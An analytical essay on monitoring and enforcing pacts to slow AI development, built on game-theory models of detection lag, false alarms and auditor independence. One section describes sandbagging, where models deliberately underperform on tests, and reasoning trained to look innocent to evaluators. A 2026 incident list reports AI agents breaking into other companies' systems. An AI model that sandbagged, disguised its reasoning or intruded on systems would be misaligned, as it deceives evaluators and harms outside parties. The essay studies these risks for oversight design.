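*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes the strongest evidence for a remedy, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

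A pact could copy this by having every member pay into a fund that assigns evaluators at random. The approach should work best for facts that a second auditor can check, such as chip use, because there is no agreed correct answer against which to check a judgement about a model's alignment. Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment would often choose from the same few organisations.

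### Models that underperform in tests

An agreement that limits capability also has to deal with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, whether or not its developer trained it to.

Evaluators inside a company can compare test results with real work. If a model fails a programming test but completes similar projects for the company's engineers, the difference needs an explanation. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, which Transluce's agreement allows. This check is promising while models need written reasoning for hard tasks, as METR found in the spring, but it becomes weaker if a company trains its model to make the reasoning look innocent.

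The AI Futures Project's suggested remedy, extra training on the tested task, has had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues had one team build models that hid their abilities and another try to identify those models. The second team could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the hidden ability, but sometimes improved honest models too. An evaluator could use this method to measure what a model can do, but a higher score afterwards would not prove that anyone had cheated.

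### Secrets and the rarity of arms control

Giving an evaluator more access might also let rivals learn more. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem explains why states so often build weapons instead of agreeing to limits that would save them all money. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but monitoring can also show an enemy where a state is weak. If the monitoring needed to reassure one side would endanger the other, they can't reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

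The example of A and B shows the same limit. With full detection and no leaks, pacing in every quarter is worth 30 to A, and racing in every quarter is worth 10. If inspections leak secrets and this reduces A's payoff by 0.5 a quarter, the pact is still worth 2.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 25. If the leaks reduce A's payoff by more than 2 a quarter, A would rather have no pact. The developer with the best methods has the most to lose from leaks, so it may refuse an inspection that everyone else accepts.

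Anthropic's redactions to METR's study raise the same problem. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, company co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that openness would have worsened the risks by helping others go faster. Outsiders can't judge whether he is right without seeing the evidence.

METR limited the harm from secrecy by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will help the board oversee OpenAI but give rivals no information.

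A yes-or-no finding suits a pact better because rivals learn whether a developer kept its promise and almost nothing about how it builds models. This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but only if rivals trust the evaluator, because they can't repeat its work. They would also have to trust it with their own secrets. An organisation that works inside several companies can apply one standard to all of them, but a single theft or indiscretion could expose all their secrets.

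### Access that a company can withdraw

A company that hosts an evaluator voluntarily can end the inspection when it becomes inconvenient, or gradually refuse requests until the evaluator sees nothing useful. As a partial defence against refusals, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the board committee, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

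A pact could also treat an evaluator's lack of access as grounds for a response. Each evaluator might send the other members a one-line confirmation every month, and a confirmation more than ten days late would trigger the response. Member A could still expel its evaluator and race, but the others would know within about 40 days. The pact would need a similar rule for refused requests, such as a list of records that no member may withhold. It would also need someone to rule on disputes.

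No AI agreement has tested such a clause, and the nuclear record suggests that it would solve only part of the problem. Other governments knew at once when North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002, but North Korea still tested its first nuclear weapon less than four years later.

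## How hidden progress and late discovery affect cooperation

A report of a breach is useful only if it reaches the other members while they can still respond. The time between the start of a breach and the moment the others learn of it is the detection lag. In the example of A and B, the lag was one quarter. Suppose instead that A races for n quarters before B finds out. A gets 4 in each of those quarters and 1 in every later quarter, which is worth

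40 − 30 × 0.9^n.

With n = 1 the total is 13, as before. With n = 10 it is 29.5, just below the 30 that A gets for keeping its promise, and with n = 11 it is 30.6. A would therefore still do better by pacing even if B took two and a half years to notice.

This result assumes that B's response hurts A as much after ten quarters as after one. If a year of secret racing gave A a lead that B could never close, A would keep receiving 4 whatever B did, so B would have to discover the racing within that year. The response window is the time within which a breach must be discovered for a response still to matter. The detection lag must be shorter than this window, with enough time left for B to act.

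### Racing ahead of safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that each choose how fast to improve their AI, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (the maximum). Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, improves at a fixed speed between the two. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes during that time. At a constant hazard of 0.75, for example, a race would last an average of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, units of time before disaster struck.

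Suppose that each unit of progress in a firm's capability raises its own profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1, and that safety improves at a speed of 0.5. If both firms pace, they improve at 0.5, in step with safety, and their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 without any danger. If both race, they improve at 1 and their profits grow at 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, which is 0.5 faster than when both pace, but they face the hazard.

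| Constant hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing, because the extra growth outweighs the danger |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either pacing or racing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, because racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that always races |

The upper boundary comes from a firm's choice when its rival keeps racing. By slowing from 1 to 0.5, the firm gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth, which is more than the danger it avoids if the hazard is below 1. If the hazard is above 1, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

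An agreement is most useful between the two boundaries, where both firms would prefer to pace but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety. For a firm with a small lead, slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.340 times its initial profit, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. The firm gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival also paced after catching up, slowing down would be worth more than racing from the start.

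In that arrangement, the firm that is behind is allowed to race until it catches up. If the trigger depended only on speed, that firm would be punished for racing even when the agreement allows it, so the trigger would also have to depend on the gap between the firms.

Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises steadily with the distance from safety, both firms may still race even if safety improves almost as fast as AI can. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for firms that also considered harm to others.

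### How long a breach can stay hidden

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm deploys each model, and so reveals it, only after a fixed lag L. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing too, and otherwise races. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for L before its rival reacts. By then it leads by L / 2, because it has improved at rate 1 and its rival at rate 0.5. The rival cannot improve faster than rate 1 either, so the lead is permanent.

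The longest lag that still deters a breach depends on how the value of pacing compares with the value of secret racing, both measured as multiples of the firm's current profit. If the firm discounts future profits at a rate of 3, pacing forever is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times current profit.

If the firm races in secret while its rival paces, its profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After discounting and a constant hazard λ, their value shrinks at a rate of 3 − 1.5 + λ, or 1.5 + λ. Once the rival finds out and races too, profits grow at only 1, so their value shrinks at 2 + λ. Adding up the profits before and after discovery gives

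1 / (1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × (1 / (1.5 + λ) − 1 / (2 + λ)).

The agreement holds as long as this is no more than 0.4. Setting it equal to 0.4 and solving for L gives the longest lag:

L = −ln(0.8 × (1 − λ) × (2 + λ)) / (1.5 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.75, for example, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.8 × 0.25 × 2.75 = 0.55. Its negative logarithm is 0.598, and dividing by 2.25 gives 0.27.

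| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Lasting profit advantage from cheating for that long | Lag as a share of the average time to disaster in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% | 55% |

The profit advantage is relative to a race that both firms began at the same time. The longest tolerable lag is zero at a hazard of 0.5 and grows without limit as the hazard approaches 1. Firms that consider the danger moderate therefore need faster indicators than firms that consider it severe. If the members of a pact disagree about the danger, the indicator has to be fast enough for the least worried member.

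The lags are in the model's units of time, not years. If a firm discounts profits at 30 percent a year, one unit is ten years, and the lag of 0.27 is almost three years. But the firm's own progress would then raise its profit by only about 20 percent a year, which is slow for a leading AI company. If its own progress instead doubled its profit every year, one unit would be 2.9 years and the lag about nine months, but the firm would have to be extremely impatient. The example shows how the longest lag depends on the hazard, but it can't be used to calculate how many weeks a pact has.

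Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator. Shortening the lag before a rival learns of progress makes pacing possible, but it remains stable for both firms to race, whatever the lag, so they would still have to agree to pace.

The case for looking inside companies may be stronger than it is in the model, where a hidden AI system produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. Real companies use their unreleased systems for research, and OpenAI's agents caused harm in July while running on unreleased systems. If hidden systems speed up work on their successors, a secret lead grows faster than in the model, and the longest tolerable lag in discovery is probably shorter.

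### When faster news makes stopping harder

In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm instead needs to find out whether its rival has stopped advancing the technology. Both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from advancing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped.

If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, the race has a definite limit. At some point the danger of the next step outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival is not advancing. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

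Fudenberg and Koh then let the news arrive after a random delay. The news is always true, but a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news having arrived. In the meantime, a firm that has stopped loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the news is too slow, racing is each firm's best reply to a racing rival, and both may race until disaster strikes. In the main numerical example, this can happen when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With much faster news, the firms may still go past the limit while each waits for the other to stop, but the maximum expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

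In the cases so far, faster news always helps, but this is no longer guaranteed when each firm fears that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Firms that are willing to stop can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow when the news arrives.

A firm that has agreed on a date to stop is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. With faster news, it loses less by waiting for that proof, which undermines the agreed date. But a firm considering stopping first worries about how long it will be the only one that has stopped, and faster news shortens that time.

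The table below gives payoffs, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas as multiples of current profit, for a firm that thinks there is an 8 percent chance its rival is willing to stop. An agreed stopping date holds if stopping then is worth more than waiting for proof. Stopping first makes sense if it is worth more than racing forever.

| Average delay of the news | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
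|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | The agreed date can hold |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both firms race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Stopping first pays |

The agreed date fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about 0.56. Better monitoring that brings the delay between those values therefore rules out the agreed date without yet making it worthwhile to stop first.

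With these numbers, the gap appears only if the firms think the chance that a rival is willing is between about 7 and 12 percent. Firms that trust each other more can start relying on one of them to stop first while the agreed date still works. If the chance is below about 5 percent, stopping first isn't worthwhile, however fast news travels.

The gap also depends on the assumption that a stop is permanent. A real company that paused first and saw no response could start again, so it would risk less by going first. A pact could reduce the temptation to wait by having evaluators at every company confirm the stop on the same day. A missing confirmation would count as a breach, so waiting for proof would itself trigger a response.

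### Two countries and a shrinking window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much monitoring an agreement needs and how long it can last. Gan considers two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either country can secretly break the agreement, and monitors might not find out in time.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
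|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that achieves it.

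Call the payoff from a successful breakout T, from a mutual pause C, and from an open race R. Suppose that monitors discover a breach at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that they find nothing within the window is e^(−mw). If they find the breach in time, the other country resumes development and both end up with R. (Whether it would really do so is a separate question.) A breach is therefore worth, on average,

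R + e^(−mw) × (T − R).

To deter a breach, this has to be no more than C, which requires

m ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w.

The logarithm, which measures the temptation to cheat, is ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383 here. With a window of 12 months, monitors need to average 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, they would take an average of 31 months to discover a breach and would find it within the window only 32 percent of the time. This is enough to deter a country that does the calculation, because it would lose much more by being caught than it would gain from a successful breakout.

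But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. It might cheat because it valued control more than its rival had assumed, or because it underestimated the monitors. To hold the chance of success to 10 percent, monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed to deter cheating.

The countries wouldn't pay for that much monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so they would pay for at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. Even at that rate and with the full 12-month window, a breach would succeed 51 percent of the time.

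The same limit determines the shortest window in which the agreement can work, which is 6.89 months (the temptation of 0.383 divided by 0.056). In a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

The window shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Because four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later therefore catches up with the frozen leader sooner.

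| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so both countries would reject the agreement at month 24. The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement has no support. An observer who compared the countries' models would see the same gap as on the first day.

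The follower initially needs 12 months to close a six-month lead because 81 percent of its progress in this scenario comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as it catches up.

A fixed deadline for detection would also fail. Suppose the agreement requires monitors to find any breach within a year, which suits the 12-month window at the start. A follower that began cheating at month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months. Monitors who found the breach after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late. The deadline has to shorten during the pause, or the agreement has to end earlier.

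| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement has support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The other country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never has support |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

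At half the monitoring cost, Gan stops at month 31.8 because the scheduled end of the pause would then come before a breach could succeed. Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so cheating becomes less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring.

In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows. A pact that also froze the number of chips could therefore keep the window open. Members would find this much harder to accept than a pause in research, because they would have to stop building data centres they also need for their customers.

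The leading AI companies may resemble each other more than Gan's two countries do. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and learns nothing from it catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement between those two could never start at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. Between countries of equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the window for an agreement depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement never has support if a six-month lead is decisive, and its support ends at month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months. On Epoch AI's public index, the median lead since early 2024 has lasted about seven weeks, which suggests that a pact among companies would need cheaper and faster monitoring than Gan's main example.

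The 18.9 months are not a forecast, since Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. A breach is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it against its rival before the race ends. If only finishing first counted, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

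### Why information can also raise risk

Older models of AI races were less favourable to transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found that the danger can rise as developers learn more about one another's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that information about rivals can also raise risk in races between states.

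Suppose developer A is about to finish a model and is deciding how much safety testing to do. Developer B is equally likely to be close behind or far behind. If A knows that B is close, it skips most of the tests, and the chance of an accident is 20 percent. If A knows that B is far behind, it does all of them, and the chance is 2 percent. If A doesn't know, it does most of them, and the chance is 8 percent. Telling A where B stands therefore raises the average risk from 8 to 11 percent. If uncertainty had instead made A nervous enough to accept a 14 percent risk, the same information would have lowered the average risk to 11 percent.

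These results differ from those of the 2026 models for two reasons.

In the older race models, each developer chooses only once. If A learns that B is close, A can cut corners, but B can't respond. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of observing and responding therefore don't arise in the race that Armstrong and his co-authors describe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and in Gan's game, information deters cheating because developers can respond to what they learn.

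The type of information also differs. In the older models, developers learn how capable their rivals are, and therefore how close the race is. In Gan's game, the countries already know the gap between them, and the monitors report only whether someone has broken the agreement.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lies in between, because the firms observe each other's capability. In the model, they start with equal capability, and capability is the sum of past effort, with no element of luck, so a firm that sees its rival ahead can be sure that the rival raced. In real AI research, a company that kept its promise could also be ahead because it had a good idea, so the same observation could start a race between two honest companies.

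For a pact, this is a reason to share findings about conduct but keep capability scores with the evaluators. Telling A that B stayed within its chip limit would reassure A without showing how close B was. Outsiders also need to know how capable models are so they can prepare for them, but governments could receive that information without rivals seeing it.

The two views can also conflict within one pact. Members who don't know how close their rivals are can't tell how much time they have to respond, so they may demand more monitoring than they need. An evaluator could deal with this by calculating that time from confidential data and telling members only its deadline for reporting a breach.

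### Delays in 2026

An incident has three dates: when it happened, when the company noticed, and when others found out. The delay before the company notices is the most urgent for its own safety, but the delay that matters for a pact lasts until the other members find out.

| What happened in 2026 | When | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restarted its largest training run | 28 August | 1 September | Four days |
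| OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems | July | About 21 July | At most three weeks |
| Anthropic paused some of its training | After incidents in July | 31 August | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's models may have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research | By 15 July | 5 November, from METR's review | Nearly four months |

All of these delays are shorter than the 6.89 months in Gan's example, but they are probably a poor guide to how long a breach would stay hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish the first three facts, and neither had an agreement with a rival that those facts could have breached, so publishing them could not have triggered a punishment. A company racing in secret would know about its breach from the first day and would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

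The fourth delay is more relevant because METR examined evidence the company had not published. It also shows that an evaluator can take months to judge capability, even when the company cooperates. Checking chip use in the job records should be quicker.

A pact that relied on releases to reveal breaches would detect them even later. Suppose a company trained a model in secret for 90 days, then used it internally for another three months before releasing it (at least one of Anthropic's models stayed unreleased for three months in 2026). Its rivals would learn of the breach after about six months. If the breach came at the start of Gan's pause, they would have six months left to respond. By month 24, the follower would have caught up before its rivals found out.

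An evaluator's monthly confirmations would expose its expulsion within 40 days, which is short enough for every window in Gan's main table. But a missing confirmation shows only that the evaluator has lost access. A company that kept its evaluator but hid the work from it would go undetected until the evaluator found the discrepancy or an employee spoke up.

The 2026 models also assume that monitors make no mistakes. In Gan's game, every finding is true. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped is never wrong, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm eventually sees exactly what its rival did. False alarms therefore can't occur, and a country that complies is never punished. More monitoring can be too expensive in Gan's game, but it can't start a race by accident. Real evaluators who reported sooner would often have weaker evidence, so a shorter detection lag could lead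 to more false accusations against honest companies.

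## Setting the alarm line when measurements err

Every estimate of compute, speed or capability contains some error, so an alarm line low enough to catch most cheats will sometimes flag a company that kept its promise. If the members raise the line to protect honest companies, more cheats escape. The example of A and B can show how much harm each mistake does.

### What false alarms cost

Let f be the false alarm rate and d the detection rate, both per quarter. When the trigger fires, each developer loses a total of L over the response. A gains g by secretly racing for one quarter, and in the example g = 4 − 3 = 1.

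If A cheats, the chance of a response rises from f to d. The response comes a quarter later and so counts 0.9 as much, which means that cheating costs A an average of 0.9 × (d − f) × L. To deter A, this must be at least g, so

L ≥ g / [0.9 × (d − f)].

The trigger also fires now and then when nobody has cheated, which costs each developer an average of 0.9 × f × L a quarter. With the mildest response that still deters cheating, the cost is

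g × f / (d − f).

With a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 50 percent, the response must reduce a developer's payoff by at least 2.5. False alarms then reduce each developer's payoff by 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11 a quarter, so pacing yields 2.89 instead of 3.

If the trigger deters cheating, everyone complies and every alarm is false. B can be nearly certain that A is innocent and still has to respond, because A would otherwise learn that alarms have no consequences. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, traces this logic to a 1984 model of cartels by Edward Green and Robert Porter. In that model, firms start a price war whenever the market price falls too low, even though weak demand may be the only cause. Members of an AI pact would likewise have to accept in advance that they will sometimes punish one another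 when no one has cheated.

The loss arises because the response hurts everyone. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine et al., 1994) proves that sufficiently patient players can avoid almost all of it if the signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's. The players can then shift payoffs from the suspect to the others instead of destroying them. For example, if A is the suspect, it might have to give B part of its compute allowance. The calculations below assume that the members can't make such transfers and that a response hurts them all equally.

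### Choosing a line for compute

Suppose the pact caps the compute that A may use in a quarter, and outsiders estimate A's use from incomplete information about its chips. About two-thirds of their estimates fall between half and twice the true figure, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. When A complies, it uses exactly the cap, and when it cheats, it uses three times as much.

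An alarm line at four times the cap is two standard deviations above A's true figure if A is pacing, so normally distributed errors push the reading over the line in 2.2 percent of quarters. If A is cheating, the line is only 0.4 standard deviations above the true figure, and 34 percent of readings exceed it.

| Alarm line | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Response needed | Cost of false alarms per quarter |
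|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cap | 16% | 72% | 2.0 | 0.28 |
| 4 times the cap | 2.2% | 34% | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| 8 times the cap | 0.13% | 7.8% | 14.5 | 0.02 |
| 10 times the cap | 0.04% | 4.1% | 27.6 | No available response is enough |

Raising the line reduces detections, but it reduces false alarms much faster. A reading above twice the cap is 4.6 times as likely if A is cheating as if A is complying, and a reading above eight times the cap is about 60 times as likely. The loss from false alarms depends only on this ratio, so it falls as the line rises.

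A higher line requires a harsher response, because the difference between the two rates shrinks as the line rises. The harshest response in the example is racing forever, under which a developer loses at most 30 − 10 = 20. A line at ten times the cap would require a loss of 27.6, which is more than racing forever can impose. The highest line that can work is about nine times the cap.

More patient developers have more to lose from a long response, so they can use a higher line with fewer false alarms. At a given line, however, patience doesn't reduce the loss, because the 0.9 cancels out of the formula.

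The case for a very high line also depends on knowing how large the errors are. If the estimates really err by a factor of 2.5, a line at eight times the cap produces nine times as many false alarms as the members expected. With the response of 14.5 they had chosen, the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.16 a quarter. At four times the cap, the same mistake triples the loss, from 0.07 to 0.21.

The table also covers only the case where A alone is under observation. If five companies faced the same payoffs and each had a separate reading, a line at four times the cap would lead to at least one false accusation in 11 percent of quarters. If each response hurt all five, every company would lose 0.37 a quarter to false alarms instead of 0.07. A larger pact therefore needs more accurate readings, a higher line, or a response that falls mainly on the accused company.

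### When the cheater chooses how much to cheat

A company that knows where the alarm line is has no reason to exceed the compute cap by exactly a factor of three. Suppose that A's gain is proportional to the increase in its research speed and that, as Gan assumes, four times the compute doubles that speed. If using three times the cap gains A 1, using twice the cap gains it 0.57 and using one and a half times the cap gains it 0.31. The table gives the response needed to deter each breach.

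| A's compute | Gain per quarter | Line at 2 times the cap | Line at 4 times | Line at 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cap | 0.31 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 53 |
| 2 times the cap | 0.57 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 30 |
| 3 times the cap | 1.00 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

When the alarm line is high, small breaches are the hardest to deter because they barely change the chance of an alarm. If the members set the line at four times the cap and chose a response of 3.5, A would not triple its compute, but it could use one and a half times the cap for a net gain of about 0.13 a quarter. With the line at eight times the cap, no response in the example could stop A from doubling its compute.

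With the alarm line at four times the cap, deterring even the smallest breaches would require a response that causes a loss of about 10, and losses from false alarms would rise from 0.07 to 0.2 a quarter. The members could instead tolerate small breaches and set the official cap somewhat below the level they want. This would involve smaller losses, but an honest company would get less compute than one that exploited the tolerance.

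### Weak signs and combined signs

Some indicators are too weak to use by themselves. Suppose a developer releases two major models unusually close together in 40 percent of quarters when it paces and in 70 percent when it races. If short release intervals triggered punishment, false alarms would reduce each developer's payoff by 0.40 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 1.33 a quarter. That is two-thirds of the 2 a quarter that each developer gains from pacing compared with mutual racing.

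An alarm must be more than 1.5 times as likely under racing as under pacing, or false alarms will cancel the whole gain. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, examines a case exactly at this limit, where a bad signal appears in a third of rounds when both players cooperate and in half when one cheats. The game is the example of A and B with 1 subtracted from every payoff. When the players value the next round at 0.8 or less of the current one, the algorithm finds that only mutual defection can be sustained, even though it also searches strategies in which the two players behave differently.

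A weak sign can be useful when combined with another. Suppose the pact has two signs, each with a quarterly false alarm rate of 5 percent and a quarterly detection rate of 50 percent, and that their errors are independent. If the trigger requires both signs, its false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent and its detection rate is 25 percent. If either sign is enough, the false alarm rate is 9.75 percent and the detection rate is 75 percent.

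| Trigger | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Response needed | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign alone | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| Both signs, independent errors | 0.25% | 25% | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Either sign, independent errors | 9.75% | 75% | 1.7 | 0.15 |
| Both signs, a shared cause of error | 4.0% | 26% | 5.0 | 0.18 |
| Either sign, a shared cause of error | 6.0% | 74% | 1.6 | 0.09 |

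If the errors are independent, requiring both signs nearly eliminates the losses from false alarms, provided the members can threaten a response almost twice as harsh. The last two rows show the case where the errors share a cause. Suppose the signs are a site's electricity use and its rented computing capacity, and a rush of customers pushes both above their lines in 4 of 100 quarters. Each sign's own error rates are the same as before.

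Requiring both signs is now worse than using either one alone. Requiring the second sign rarely spares an honest company, because the same rush of customers set off both, but it still lets many cheats escape. Punishing when either sign appears now does the least harm. The members would therefore need to know why each sign errs, as well as how often, before choosing a rule. For example, two estimates based on the same guess about chip efficiency provide little more evidence than one.

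Shared errors can also help when the members compare companies. If the same faulty method overestimates A's and B's compute by the same factor, the ratio between the estimates is still correct, so a breach by A alone would still show up in the comparison. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) studied correlated errors in a laboratory game where the public signal about each player is sometimes wrong. In one version, the errors are related in a way that could, in theory, let the players cooperate fully. A pact could use this by having one evaluator measure every member with the same method, though this wouldn't reveal a breach that all of them committed together.

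### How often to review the readings

More frequent reviews help when information is perfect, because a cheat has less time before the others react. They do not always help when information is imperfect, as Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. The paper distinguishes among greater patience, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays before accumulated information reaches the players. All three have the same effect when monitoring is perfect, but not when it is imperfect.

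In the compute example, suppose the quarterly estimate averages many daily readings with independent errors. A monthly estimate then uses a third of the data, so the typical error grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 3.3. Suppose also that A can change its conduct as often as the members review it, and that the members keep the response at 3.5 and set the alarm line as high as they can while still deterring a breach.

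| Review | Chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 14% | 0.53 |
| Monthly | 5% | 0.17 |
| Quarterly | 2% | 0.07 |

A month of cheating gains A only a third as much as a quarter of cheating, but one month's reading is also much less informative. To deter the smaller breach with poorer evidence, the members have to respond to readings that honest companies also produce fairly often. With daily reviews, no response deters cheating, because false alarms destroy so much of the pact's value that losing the rest is too small a punishment.

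Very infrequent reviews fail for another reason. If A could race for a year before a review, its discounted gain would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. A response that sets A back 3.5 four quarters later amounts to a loss of only 2.3 when discounted to the start, so it wouldn't deter A even if detection were certain.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz found the same pattern in a model of two firms that secretly choose how much to produce and see only a noisy market price. The best interval between output changes is neither very short nor very long. In their numerical example, a perfect cartel would raise profits 12.5 percent above the competitive level, but firms that adjust output 100 times a year can gain at most 1.5 percent. The gain disappears as the interval shrinks toward zero, even when anyone looking at the price could tell whether the firms are colluding.

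Their result holds only if information arrives continuously without sudden events, the firms can react quickly, and the signal reveals only the firms' total output. The cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to maintain a target price. The price stayed low, and the members couldn't establish who was responsible, although one of them, ADM, was overproducing. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that sold more than its share would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Under the new arrangement, the members could identify the cheat, pool a month of data, and compensate the others instead of starting a price war.

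Sudden events call for a different rule than continuous readings. In the model by Pearce and colleagues, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain it, some cooperation can survive frequent decisions if cheating makes distinct pieces of bad news more likely, but not if the only news is good news that cheating makes rarer, because a short period without news is normal. An AI pact could therefore respond at once when an inspector finds an undeclared cluster of chips, but should pool estimates of electricity use over weeks or months. It should never punish a developer for going a week without a new safety paper.

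Pooling works only if the members don't see the individual readings before the review. Suppose A learned after two months that its estimates had been low by chance. It could race in the third month with little risk of crossing the line for the quarter. B could expect this and race as well. An evaluator should therefore collect the readings continuously but keep them confidential until the scheduled review. The interval between reviews also has to fit within the response window, so the members may have to review more often than would otherwise be best and accept the extra false alarms.

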